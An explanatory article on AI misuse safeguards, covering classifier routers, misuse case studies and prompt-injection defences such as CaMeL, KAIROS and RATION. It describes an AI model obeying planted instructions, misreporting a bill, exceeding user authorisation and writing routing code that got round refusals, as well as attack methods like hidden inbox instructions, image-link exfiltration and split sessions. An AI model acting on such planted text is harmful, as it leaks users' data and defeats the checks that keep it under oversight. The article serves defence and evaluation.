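With GPT-5.6, when one of the additional safety checks delayed an answer, OpenAI let the user either wait or retry with a faster but less capable model. A programmer with a hard problem might wait for the better model, while someone with an easy one would probably switch. The Codex design didn't offer this choice and gave both users the weaker model.

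OpenAI's safeguards for developers act when suspicious traffic passes a defined threshold. This disadvantages professional penetration testers, as any count of flags by account would, because their ordinary work generates suspicious requests all day.

OpenAI doesn't expect these safeguards to control what a developer's own agent does. For agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI tells developers to check each proposed tool call against the work they have approved, and to deny actions when that check is unavailable. The refund change needs this kind of protection too.

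### Why misses are hard to count

When harms are rare, it is impractical for a developer to estimate its router's misses by reading a random sample of the conversations the router let through. Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is restricted and the router catches 90% of them. Reviewers would then have to read an average of about 100,000 of the conversations it let through to find one miss. An automated reviewer would raise far more false alarms than it would find misses.

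Attackers can get better data on what safeguards miss, because they know what they are trying to obtain. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes an unauthorised AI lab that wanted Claude's private reasoning to train its own model. The lab sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique. Most failed, and the lab built a larger operation on the techniques that worked.

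Field data can therefore mislead a developer about whether to loosen or tighten a threshold. Users welcome each loosening right away, while any extra misses stay hidden until an investigator finds them or somebody gets hurt. Anthropic's August update may well have been a real improvement, but users would have responded in much the same way to a careless one.

### Traffic that never reached the classifier

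All the error rates so far assume that the classifier is running. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biology classifiers hadn't been running on conversations with the contractors who rate and test its models. Drawing on the company's risk report, Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that about 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges with no biology blocking from May 2025 to April 2026. These exchanges involved earlier models, since Fable 5 hadn't launched yet.

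The cause was a setting intended for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic, so Anthropic had no list of suspicious exchanges to investigate. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors' checks couldn't have stopped even a fairly unsophisticated attacker. Anthropic concedes that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

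The company later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate safety testing. So few among 133 million exchanges makes widespread misuse unlikely, but the review can't rule out misuse by a careful individual. It covered what people typed, so it could easily have missed a harmful project split into ordinary-looking questions, and for some of the traffic it came more than a year late.

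A gap like this can matter more than a classifier's measured recall. If 2% of traffic skips a router that catches 99% of the restricted requests it receives, the system still catches about 97% of them, as long as misuse is spread evenly across traffic. But an attacker who knows about the gap will send everything through it, and the router will catch none of those requests.

Anthropic's main concern was that similar gaps might exist elsewhere. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, shares this concern and suspects that people who claim to have beaten the classifiers may often have found a way around them rather than a jailbreak. The same risk report describes a few contractors who found a flaw that gave them unrestricted access to Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model. Anthropic checked the logs and judged the risk low. Red-teaming a classifier won't find problems like these,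 because testers attack the classifier where it is switched on.

### What review across conversations adds

Anthropic's September threat report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its investigators could compare conversations, accounts and payment details. A router that judged one conversation at a time would have missed some of what they found.

The clearest case is a company that used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake people on a network of dating apps. At least 25,000 real people talked to them during two weeks in April. Claude's instructions read like those of an ordinary companion app. The fraud was in the business around the conversations, because customers paid to talk to what they believed were humans. Even a perfect classifier would usually have found nothing to flag in any one of these exchanges.

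Other groups split up their work deliberately. One was an Iranian group building malware, made up of real attackers rather than paid testers. Claude refused nine of its ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards did less well when the group broke the work into smaller sessions.

In biology, investigating a flagged request sometimes uncovered much more than the request itself. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. A military institute was to carry out the proposed research, which would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity better. The classifier blocked every exchange about the application, which any router benchmark would count as a complete success. Investigators then discovered that the request came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The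 platform had its own router, which used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic closed the accounts, but the operator returned within days and then extended the router to send biology prompts to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the operator described the job as fixing excessive refusals.

A fallback to a weaker model limits what a user gets from one developer, but not what they can get elsewhere. Anthropic's classifiers also pushed a researcher working on bird flu towards Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of its weakest models, and the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with them over several weeks. Anthropic judged that these models provided mostly clerical help, so routing down roughly worked as intended.

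In other cases, the classifier let the work through as intended. One customer of a reseller used Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The stated aim was to weaken the virus. Two other researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, and one told it to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. The classifier on those models was meant to stop novices from making known weapons, and this was expert work on new compounds with possible medical uses. A more accurate classifier with the same rules would also have allowed these cases, so they should not be counted as misses.

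Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states. It found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable dual-use potential. The company doesn't claim that the scientists in its case studies intended any harm. The finding is evidence that such institutions regularly use Claude despite being barred from it, but the figure isn't a count of weapons projects and shouldn't be extended to users in general.

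The only misuse in the report that involved Fable or Mythos models was one case of illicit distillation. This is a mildly encouraging sign about Fable's router, but Fable 5 was available for only about two of the nine months covered, and the people most able to get past its safeguards are probably also good at avoiding investigators.

Review also misses real problems. Thezvi describes how Anthropic monitors its staff's use of AI agents in two stages, the first flagging suspicious work and the second filtering out false alarms. The second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems. Staff then read about 50 of the remaining records a week. Public traffic is harder to review because Anthropic has agreed to store nothing for some business customers, and the chikungunya platform used such a service to hide its content.

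Even with complete records, an investigator reading the toxin researchers' conversations would have found the same plausible medical purpose that the classifier detected. The work was worrying because of who was paying for it and how the accounts had been set up. Anthropic concluded that safe access to this kind of biology will require evidence about the user's account and institution, which a classifier can't get from the request itself, however well it is tuned.

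## Fixing an agent's permissions in advance

A router has to judge text that an attacker may have written. An operator can avoid part of that problem by setting an agent's permissions before it reads any such text and enforcing them in ordinary code. For example, if the agent that edits the refund code cannot deploy changes, a misjudged request cannot cause it to deploy them.

In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder described the principle of least privilege, under which each part of a system holds only the authority it needs for its current task. Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026) apply it to agents in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*. They regard agents as natural "confused deputies", a security term for programs that outsiders can trick into misusing authority they legitimately hold. Least privilege often prevents an agent from attempting an action at all, whereas a guard decides whether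 to allow an action the agent has already attempted.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) turn this into a rule for language models in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. Their rule is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The agent's permissions therefore have to come from information that an attacker can't write, usually the user's request and the operator's rules.

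### An inbox with a hidden instruction

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise her inbox. A message from a stranger contains an instruction in white text for the agent to forward her files to an outside address.

A classifier might catch the attempt, but Claude Code's missed 5.7% of such attempts in one test. At that rate, if the agent obeyed the hidden instruction in 100 inboxes, the files would leak from about six of them. An attacker who could keep trying new disguises would succeed more often. Newer models usually ignore planted instructions, which reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

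An agent that can only read mail and show text to the user can't forward anything, whatever instructions a message contains, so the operator doesn't have to anticipate their wording. A user who wants a summary loses nothing, because summarizing mail doesn't require forwarding it.

But the restriction must cover every way the agent could send data out. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, points out that an agent can leak data through a link or an image whose web address contains the stolen text. Merely displaying the image sends that text to the attacker's server, so the application must also limit links and images to approved sites. An agent that can run scripts may be able to send a file without the email tool. The stranger can also still corrupt the summary, for example by getting the agent to leave out a warning from the user's bank.

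### Keeping the planner away from the mail

If the user also wants the agent to answer her emails, it needs to read untrusted text and to send messages. Willison's dual-model pattern divides these jobs between a privileged model, which can use tools, and a quarantined model, which can't. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them. For the inbox summary, it works like this:

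1. The controller gives the user's request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the latest emails. The controller fetches them and stores them under a name such as VAR1, and the privileged model receives only the name.
3. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to summarise VAR1. The controller inserts the real text.
4. The controller stores the summary as VAR2, again telling the privileged model only the name.
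5. The privileged model asks the controller to display VAR2 to the user.

The hidden instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which has no tools. The privileged model may receive the quarantined model's answer directly if the controller can check that the answer belongs to a fixed set, such as "invoice" or "not an invoice".

The pattern guarantees that planted text can't determine the agent's actions if two assumptions hold. The first is that the user's message is safe, which won't be true if someone tricks the user into pasting in an attacker's text. The second is that the controller never passes untrusted text to the privileged model, a rule that a careless new feature could easily break. Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use.

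It also leaves a gap that Willison hadn't noticed. Suppose the user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to find the address and send the document there. The quarantined model has to extract the address, so an instruction hidden in the notes can make it return the attacker's address. The agent then sends the document to the attacker, even though the plan hasn't changed.

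### Tracking where each value came from

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind closed this gap in 2025 with a system called CaMeL. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python before anything untrusted arrives. A custom interpreter then runs the program and attaches labels, called capabilities, to every value. The labels record where a value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026).

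In the example with Bob, the interpreter labels the address as coming from the notes. Before it sends the document, it runs a policy, a small function that allows or denies the call. The policy might require that the user already trust the recipient. If the user doesn't, the system can ask them (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*).

CaMeL therefore controls both the choice of actions and the values they use. This protection depends on someone writing good policies and keeping them current, and on the interpreter tracking every value correctly. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes cases where the interpreter fails to do so. CaMeL labels a variable as secret when secret data causes the program to change it, but not when secret data causes the program to leave it unchanged. For example, a program could leave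 a marker unchanged only if the user's bank balance was high, then send an email only if the marker was unchanged. The email would reveal that the balance was high, and CaMeL would let it through. An outsider would have trouble getting the planner to write such a program, but the case shows that CaMeL's guarantee was weaker than its design suggests.

CaMeL also checks its policies one call at a time, as the program runs. Suppose a company requires approval before an agent cuts a computer off from the network. If the plan omits the approval, CaMeL detects the omission only when it reaches that step, perhaps after a long and expensive analysis. Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole plan before it runs. They convert it into a map of every path the program could take and use a standard verification tool to search for a path that breaks a rule. If the tool finds one, the planner gets it as feedback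 and tries again. The map simplifies loops, so the check may reject some safe plans.

### Six patterns and what they leave open

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues place these systems among six design patterns. Each pattern limits what planted text can do but makes the agent somewhat less flexible.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker's text can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The agent picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing, if the text is in the results |
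| Plan then execute | The agent fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | The contents of those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | An isolated model handles each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer for that document |
| Dual model | A model without tools reads the data, and the planner handles the results by name | The text and values that the first model returns |
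| Code then execute | The agent writes a full program, then runs it on the data | The contents of permitted calls |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the agent writes its reply | The first action, if the text is in the prompt |

CaMeL is an example of code then execute, with its policies as an extra check on the contents of each call.

The patterns suit some jobs much better than others. An email assistant loses little by planning first, because the order of its actions rarely depends on what the emails contain. A file assistant is harder to protect, because even if its plan allows only searching for files and moving them, planted text could make it find confidential files and move them to a public drive. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend building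 narrower agents, deliberately giving up some usefulness.

### How many tasks the agent still completes

On AgentDojo, the benchmark of everyday tasks with planted instructions, CaMeL stops almost every attack but completes far fewer tasks. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (*KAIROS*, 2026) and Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (*RATION*, 2026) both ran CaMeL to compare it with their own systems. The table gives the share of tasks completed without an attack.

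| Test | Agent's model | No defence | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hempel and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 38.0% |
| Hempel and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B | 87.0% | 40.4% |
| Du and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 86.0% | 42.5% |

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to teams of agents, describes the drop in task completion as comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning. The reruns don't support calling the drop modest, but *AutoDojo* (2026) provides some support for the prediction. In its tests, CaMeL completed 26% of tasks with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with the newer GPT-5.4-mini.

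Part of the loss comes from the test setup, since nobody was available to approve a blocked action in Hempel and colleagues' experiments. In a real product, CaMeL could ask the user about an unfamiliar recipient, so some of the failed tasks would instead pause for the user's approval.

Garby and colleagues measured the effect of planning first separately from the effect of the policies. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, CaMeL completed 67–71% with its policies off and 37.5% with them on. The policies block tasks such as paying a bill whose account number is in a file, because the number comes from an untrusted source. In 97 of the test's 144 combinations of a task and an attack, the attack needed a step that a plan for the user's task would never include, so planning first should usually be enough to stop it. In the other 47, CaMeL without policies resisted the attack in 138 of 141 runs with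 one of the models. The policies stopped the remaining three but cut the number of completed tasks by nearly half. The test may understate the policies' benefit, because a real attacker would concentrate on those 47 combinations.

A simpler defence has the agent commit to a list of tools before it starts, then disables the rest. In *The Same Zero* (2026), this stopped every attack on the banking tasks, but the agent completed only 25.0% of its tasks, compared with 86.6% with no defence. With a short list, the agent gets stuck whenever it discovers partway through a task that it needs another tool.

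### Letting some judgement back in

Several systems from 2026 complete many more tasks than CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026) completed 59 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, compared with 29 for CaMeL, by letting the agent choose each tool after seeing the previous tool's result. Two other systems, KAIROS and RANDORI, show the source of the improvement more clearly.

Hempel and colleagues' KAIROS runs the agent inside a virtual machine and checks every file change and network request that leaves it, so a script the agent writes gets the same check as an ordinary tool call. Fixed rules block anything the operator has forbidden. They release an action if the values that control it, such as a recipient or a command, come from a trusted source and its data is allowed to go to its destination. KAIROS holds everything else while the agent keeps working on a private copy of the files.

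Holding an action gives evidence time to appear. Suppose an online guide tells a coding agent to install a small program that runs whenever someone saves a version of the code. Many projects use such programs, so refusing them all would block legitimate work. KAIROS holds the installation and lets the agent continue. When the program runs and tries to send out the user's private key, the rules block the attempt, and KAIROS discards the program before it reaches the real project. A second language model decides whether to release each held action, using the record of events so far.

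This defence reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed 85.1% of its tasks, about as many as without a defence. When Hempel and colleagues removed the second model and refused every held action, the attack rate barely changed, but task completion fell to 42.7%, close to CaMeL's 38.0% in the same test. Fixed rules therefore provided most of the security, while half of the completed tasks depended on a language model's judgement.

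That judgement is a classification step, and an attacker can target it because the second model must read some untrusted text to decide. But KAIROS consults the model only on actions its rules can't settle, and the model can't overturn a refusal. Against an attacker that kept rewriting its instructions, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% without a defence. AgentDojo's tools are simulated, so Hempel and colleagues connected KAIROS to them through an adapter. The results are weaker evidence about a real virtual machine, where the monitor works from file operations and web requests instead of clearly named tools.

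Garby and colleagues built an agent, RANDORI, that can make limited exceptions for outside data. Before its planner reads anything untrusted, it can declare that it will accept a particular piece of data for a particular purpose, such as the account number in a bill. With GPT-5.2, RANDORI completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice the share CaMeL completed with its policies on. With another model, Qwen3.7-plus, removing the declarations cut completion from 75% to 62.5%. The suite has only 16 tasks, so these rates could easily be off by almost 20 points. Attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. A computer-checked proof covers how the system tracks data, but a declaration is a deliberate exception, and a model decides when to make one.

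### RATION: a task category and a fixed monitor

Du and colleagues' RATION is closer to the routers in earlier sections because it sorts the request first. It then leaves enforcement to ordinary code.

1. Before deployment, a language model groups past requests into a few task categories, such as scheduling. For each category, the system records which tools the agent used and how much it did, measured in total tool calls, calls that change data or contact someone, and tokens. It sets each usage limit at the 95th percentile of past runs.
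2. When a request arrives, a language model picks its category. It also extracts any limits the user stated, such as a named recipient or a maximum payment.
3. A monitor checks every tool call. It blocks calls that break a stated limit or use a tool outside the category's list.
4. If the agent exceeds a usage limit, the monitor holds the call and asks the agent to reconsider. It then raises that limit by half.

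Suppose a user asks the agent to process a quote and email an acknowledgement to Alice. The quote contains an instruction to send a copy to an outside "auditor". The monitor blocks the email to the auditor because the user named only Alice. If the agent keeps trying other ways to involve the auditor, the extra calls may exceed a usage limit.

Du and colleagues tested RATION on four benchmarks. "Completed" again means tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

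| Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded: no defence | CaMeL | RATION | Completed: no defence | CaMeL | RATION |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 86.0% | 42.5% | 83.6% |
| AgentDyn (open-ended tasks) | 53.7% | 0.2% | 1.4% | 68.3% | 0.0% | 63.3% |
| ASB | 46.8% | 19.0% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 44.8% | 80.0% |
| DTap (14 kinds of work) | 38.7% | 28.4% | 16.5% | 80.7% | 68.7% | 80.4% |

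CaMeL completed none of the open-ended tasks, in which the agent has to work out what to do as it goes. RATION completed nearly as many as an undefended agent. However, RATION's usage limits came from an undefended agent's runs on other tasks in the same benchmark. Those tasks probably resemble the test tasks more than a company's old logs resemble its future requests.

The category matters less than the design suggests. Du and colleagues checked 100 category assignments by hand and found them all sensible, but using one policy for all telecom tasks instead of one per category raised the attack success rate only from 6.4% to 7.5%. The limits taken from the user's request had a much larger effect, reducing the attack success rate from 42.3% to 14.7% before the monitor applied any tool list. The important judgement is therefore how the model interprets the request. If the user says "reply to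 whoever sent the quote", there is no name to extract, and the agent gets less protection.

RATION also gives a request that fits no category every available tool and the highest usage limits, so a sorting failure leaves the agent with more freedom. An agent influenced by an attacker could keep insisting that a call is necessary while its limit rises from 10 calls to 15, then 22. Du and colleagues tried planting text that told the agent to say yes at any checkpoint. This succeeded only 0.6% of the time, but they tested just one handwritten attack.

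When an automated system refined attacks over many attempts, they succeeded up to 15.7% of the time. All of the successful attacks altered the descriptions of the agent's tools, which RATION assumes are trustworthy. Restoring the original descriptions reduced the rate to 1.2%. That assumption may not hold when an operator connects an agent to other companies' tools.

Limits of this kind can also restrain an agent that nobody is attacking. In one test, users asked for a web page that didn't exist. Undefended agents exceeded the user's authorisation in 83.3% of runs, for instance by probing other addresses on the site, while agents with RATION never did.

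### Risk-aware causal gating: hiding a tool until the agent needs it

Iyer and Suresh Babu's system, risk-aware causal gating, changes which tools the agent has at each step. Every tool comes with a description of what it requires, what it produces and how risky it is. The system searches for the cheapest route from the current state to the user's goal, using the score

score = Σ cost + λ Σ risk

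Risk is 0 for tools that only read, 1 for changes the user can reverse, and 4 for actions that are irreversible, visible to outsiders or involve money. The operator chooses λ, the weight on risk. Each step adds 1 plus λ times its risk to a route's score, and the system picks the route with the lowest score. Suppose the agent could reach the goal with one step of risk 4 or three steps of risk 0. If λ is 0.25, the risky route scores 2 and the safe one 3, so the system picks the risky route. If λ is 2, the scores are 9 and 3, so it picks the safe one.

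The system then gives the agent only the next tools on that route. A risky tool stays hidden until a trusted step has recorded the authorisation it requires. An agent asked to summarise an email needs only to search, read and summarise, so it never sees the sending tool. An agent asked to answer an email gets the sending tool only after a trusted step has confirmed the recipient.

Iyer and Suresh Babu first tested this with a simple program that obeys any planted instruction it can. With all 100 tools visible, every attack succeeded. When the system showed only the tools needed for the next step but ignored their risk, 25% of attacks succeeded. With risk-aware gating and λ at 2, no attacks succeeded, and the program still completed all 182 ordinary tasks. In tests with seven commercial language models, the attack success rate also fell from 25% to zero.

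Those figures show that the mechanism works as intended, but they are little guide to how often it would help in practice. The researchers wrote the tasks, attacks and risk labels themselves. The 25% comes from 20 of their 80 stress tasks, which they designed to include a risky shortcut. They haven't tested the system on AgentDojo. When they let planted text forge the authorisation record, a quarter of the attacks succeeded again.

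Someone still has to classify the tools. Two people labelled each one by hand and took the higher label when they disagreed. They did this once, with no attacker's text in front of them, which is much easier than judging each request as it comes in. A real agent would also have to classify the user's request by working out the goal from the user's words, whereas each test task came with its goal already written in the system's own terms. If the agent read "deal with Dana's email" as a request to reply, the route would include the sending tool.

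### Asking a person before an irreversible action

Some permissions are too dangerous to grant in advance, but removing them would stop the agent from doing work the user wants. The refund agent's user, for example, wants the change to go live eventually. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends three tiers of oversight, based on an action's impact and whether someone can reverse it. The agent does low-risk, reversible work alone, informs the operator about medium-risk actions, and waits for approval before doing anything high-risk or irreversible. Editing a test copy of the refund code would fall in the first tier, and deploying the change would fall in the third.

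Fixed rules should assign the risk tier, because a language model that reads the same untrusted text as the agent could be manipulated into rating a dangerous action as minor. AWS allows a model's rating only as an extra input that fixed rules then check. Willison similarly worried in 2023 about systems that learn which actions to approve automatically, since attackers look for the cases these systems get wrong.

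People who approve an agent's actions can still become fatigued, as Anthropic's testers did. During ordinary work, KAIROS's rules settled 83% of actions and passed the rest to a second model, which approved all but one. A person in that model's place might do badly, because they would be asked about roughly one action in six and the answer would almost always be yes.

Narrower permissions can reduce how many questions an agent asks, and well-designed questions can make the answers more useful. AWS advises showing reviewers the proposed action, the agent's reasoning and the likely consequences, and usually blocking the action if nobody replies in time. A reviewer can also approve a routine operation once for future use, as long as the approval covers only a specific command or resource. This would prevent the problem with the user's "yes" to the refund change, because her approval would apply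 only to one exact deployment with its safety checks, and the agent would have to ask again before trying to skip a check.

This is sensible advice, but nobody has yet shown by experiment how far it reduces fatigue. Even an attentive reviewer can miss things. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an attacker can hide stolen data in an email using invisible characters, and that checking a message through a voice assistant is harder than reading it.

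### When the user tells the agent to obey a document

All of these systems still need a classifier, because they guess the necessary permissions from the user's request. But they classify at a better point, using text from a trusted user before an attacker can interfere. If the guess is too narrow, the task fails and the user notices. A guess that is too broad is more worrying, because the agent gets authority it doesn't need without the user noticing.

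Permissions are hardest to guess in advance when the user lets someone else decide what the agent should do. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. In Garby and colleagues' tests with the policies turned off, CaMeL's planner wrote a program that could carry out any instruction in the file. The planner wrote the program before the agent read anything, as the design requires, but the program let whoever wrote the file choose the action. Both successful attacks on RANDORI replaced a file of payment instructions that the user had told the agent to follow. The attacks that got past KAIROS after being repeatedly rewritten also exploited tasks of this kind.

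Tracking data can't solve this problem, because the user did authorise the agent to follow the document. The agent would have to judge whether the payment looks suspicious, or ask her. An operator could limit the damage with a rule that sets a maximum payment or allows payments only to known payees.

### When the answer itself does the harm

Permissions control actions, so they offer little protection when the harm is in the text of an answer. In one of the successful attacks on RATION, the agent correctly looked up a customer's internet bill, which was $75.89. It then followed an instruction in an altered tool description to round up, and reported $80. Every tool call was legitimate, and the monitor doesn't check what the agent tells the user. KAIROS excludes harmful answers from its guarantees.

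A false bill is minor compared with the requests that Fable's router is meant to stop. Someone who asks for a working exploit or a way to make a virus more dangerous may need only the answer, so taking away the agent's email, files and internet access wouldn't make the answer less useful. The dual-model pattern and CaMeL protect an honest user from strangers' text, but here the user may be the attacker. For these requests, an operator can decide in advance only which model will answer and who may use it.

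## Separate models and verified users

When the answer itself is harmful, a developer can limit who gets it, have a weaker model give it, or keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model during training. Anthropic separates users with its Fable and Mythos models. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but Mythos has looser safeguards, and Anthropic lets only people and organisations it has vetted access Mythos directly.

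Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so only the safeguards keep the public from using the restricted abilities. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5 where its classifiers didn't trigger, and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they did. If the classifiers miss a restricted request, an unvetted user gets roughly the help a Mythos user would get.

### What a verified identity adds

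A vaccine researcher and an attacker can ask the same question about viral surface proteins in the same words. In a made-up example, suppose 100,000 people want to ask it and 100 of them mean harm. Suppose also that the developer checks everyone's identity and employer, and that the check admits 60% of the honest people and 2% of the attackers.

| Group | Honest people | Attackers | Chance that a person means harm |
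|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 99,900 | 100 | 0.1% |
| Verified | 59,940 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Not verified | 39,960 | 98 | 0.24% |

If helping an attacker is 10,000 times as bad as refusing an honest person, the developer should withhold the answer when the chance of harm is above about 0.01%. A developer who had only the text would have to refuse all 100,000 people. With verification, the developer could answer 59,940 honest people but would also help two attackers.

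If a miss is 100,000 times as bad, as in the earlier example of dangerous pathogens, the limit drops to 0.001%, and even the verified group is too risky unless the check admits far fewer attackers. This may partly explain why vetted access has come later in biology. By early June 2026, about 200 organisations had access to a Mythos model for finding software flaws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). In late August, Anthropic was still setting up a Mythos programme for life scientists with the US government and had only just enrolled the first participants.

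### Anthropic's verification programmes

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming that flaws are real | Authorised attacks on a client's or employer's systems, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
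| Applicants | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| User limit | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; the US government takes part |

An individual must show a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must provide its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, it must also provide evidence that it does red-team work. A small testing firm without industry accreditation, for example, must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply a recent report or client reference. A company's own testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

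Approval loosens the cyber safeguards according to the tier. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data remain forbidden in every tier, as does any request with a stated malicious purpose. The biology safeguards don't change. Anthropic warns approved users that the classifiers will still block some permitted work.

The programmer who wanted an exploit for the refund page to convince a colleague could apply for Defense Access, which covers confirming that a flaw is real, and perhaps hear back within two days. Developing exploits requires Red Team Access, and a small company without a testing team would probably not qualify. Verification moves the router's boundary, but a classifier still has to decide whether this request is confirmation or exploit development, and it can be wrong.

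The Life Sciences Verification Program is the equivalent for biology. It gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biological work. A virologist who also tests network security would need approval under both programmes.

### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began with similar levels. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a request for code that demonstrates a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 either flags the chat or offers a harmless substitute, such as a scanner that looks for vulnerable versions. For a verified defender, the same model builds a vulnerable test server and an exploit that works on it.

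The user then asks the model to run a command on a live server through the exploit. GPT-5.5 declines even for the verified defender and offers to check systems the user owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which requires stronger verification, builds the attack and tries it on a local copy. OpenAI trained this model mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5 and didn't intend it to be much more capable. The difference in permissiveness is therefore partly in the weights, whereas Fable and Mythos differ only in their safeguards.

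The example's request doesn't show who owns the live server. A passport and a business registration show who is asking, but not whether they may attack a particular target. OpenAI acknowledges this gap by making wider access depend on greater confidence about the targets and the authorisation as well as the user. Its terms allow customers to work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, but the terms can't stop an attack as it happens.

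TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported that OpenAI introduced tiers called Blue and Red in August 2026. In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a successor trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. This training should help when an honest tester's agent strays towards a neighbouring system, but it helps less against a dishonest tester, who can include the victim's system in the scope.

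In biology, OpenAI vets institutions more than individuals. It selects institutions for its life science programme by considering their biosafety, security and planned work. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects. Related OpenAI terms restrict customers to research that their institution has authorised and that they described in their application. Institutional approval is useful evidence because a laboratory usually has people who know whether a project exists, but it is weak evidence if the institution itself is hiding the project's purpose.

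### The people a check excludes

*Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O'Shei, 2026) argues that vetted access favours companies that can afford expensive compliance contracts. Those companies depend on open-source software, whose maintainers often have no security budget. Attackers will eventually get similar tools, and the maintainers may then face many newly found flaws without the head start the companies had.

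The argument is stronger for some programmes than others. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that GPT-6 Cyber went first to a small number of approved customers. OpenAI also considers an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem, which probably favours large firms. But Anthropic accepts individual open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters for Defense Access, and OpenAI offers selected maintainers a tool that finds and fixes flaws. Independent researchers who write exploits are the most clearly excluded, because Anthropic's two higher tiers accept no individuals, however skilled.

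Access can also depend on nationality. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that after the export controls in June, the company restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations once the government approved. A foreign defender could have passed every check and still been unable to use the model.

A developer can offer some of a model's benefits without giving people direct access to it. Claude Security runs on Mythos 5.2 and is open to all of Anthropic's Enterprise customers. It scans their code and suggests patches, which people review. This is the nearest equivalent to tool permissions for dangerous knowledge, because customers can get only a fixed kind of output. Someone who obtained another company's code could perhaps still scan it for weaknesses.

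### Stolen accounts, shared accounts and insiders

In the invented example, two attackers passed the identity check. If thieves took over one in a thousand of the 59,940 honest accounts during a year, about 60 more attackers would gain access. Account security could then matter more than the identity check. These accounts are also more valuable to steal because their safeguards are looser.

Anthropic's Defense Access currently requires multi-factor authentication and new API keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working. From December 15, 2026, it will also require phishing-resistant login and ban long-lived keys. Red Team Access already requires phishing-resistant login, organisation-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Applicants attest to these controls themselves, which is weaker than an inspection, although Anthropic's developer console enforces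 some of the API key settings.

Shared access is a problem even without theft. On a Team plan, Defense Access applies to every user, so an accountant would have the same looser safeguards as the security staff. The higher tiers limit the number of users, and if an organisation exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose access. Both companies forbid customers to resell access. Anthropic makes exceptions for services it has reviewed, such as a firm whose own staff operate Claude and give clients only the finished work. An unrestricted exception would give a reseller's customers access without any check, as happened with the biology platform that served scientists in unsupported countries.

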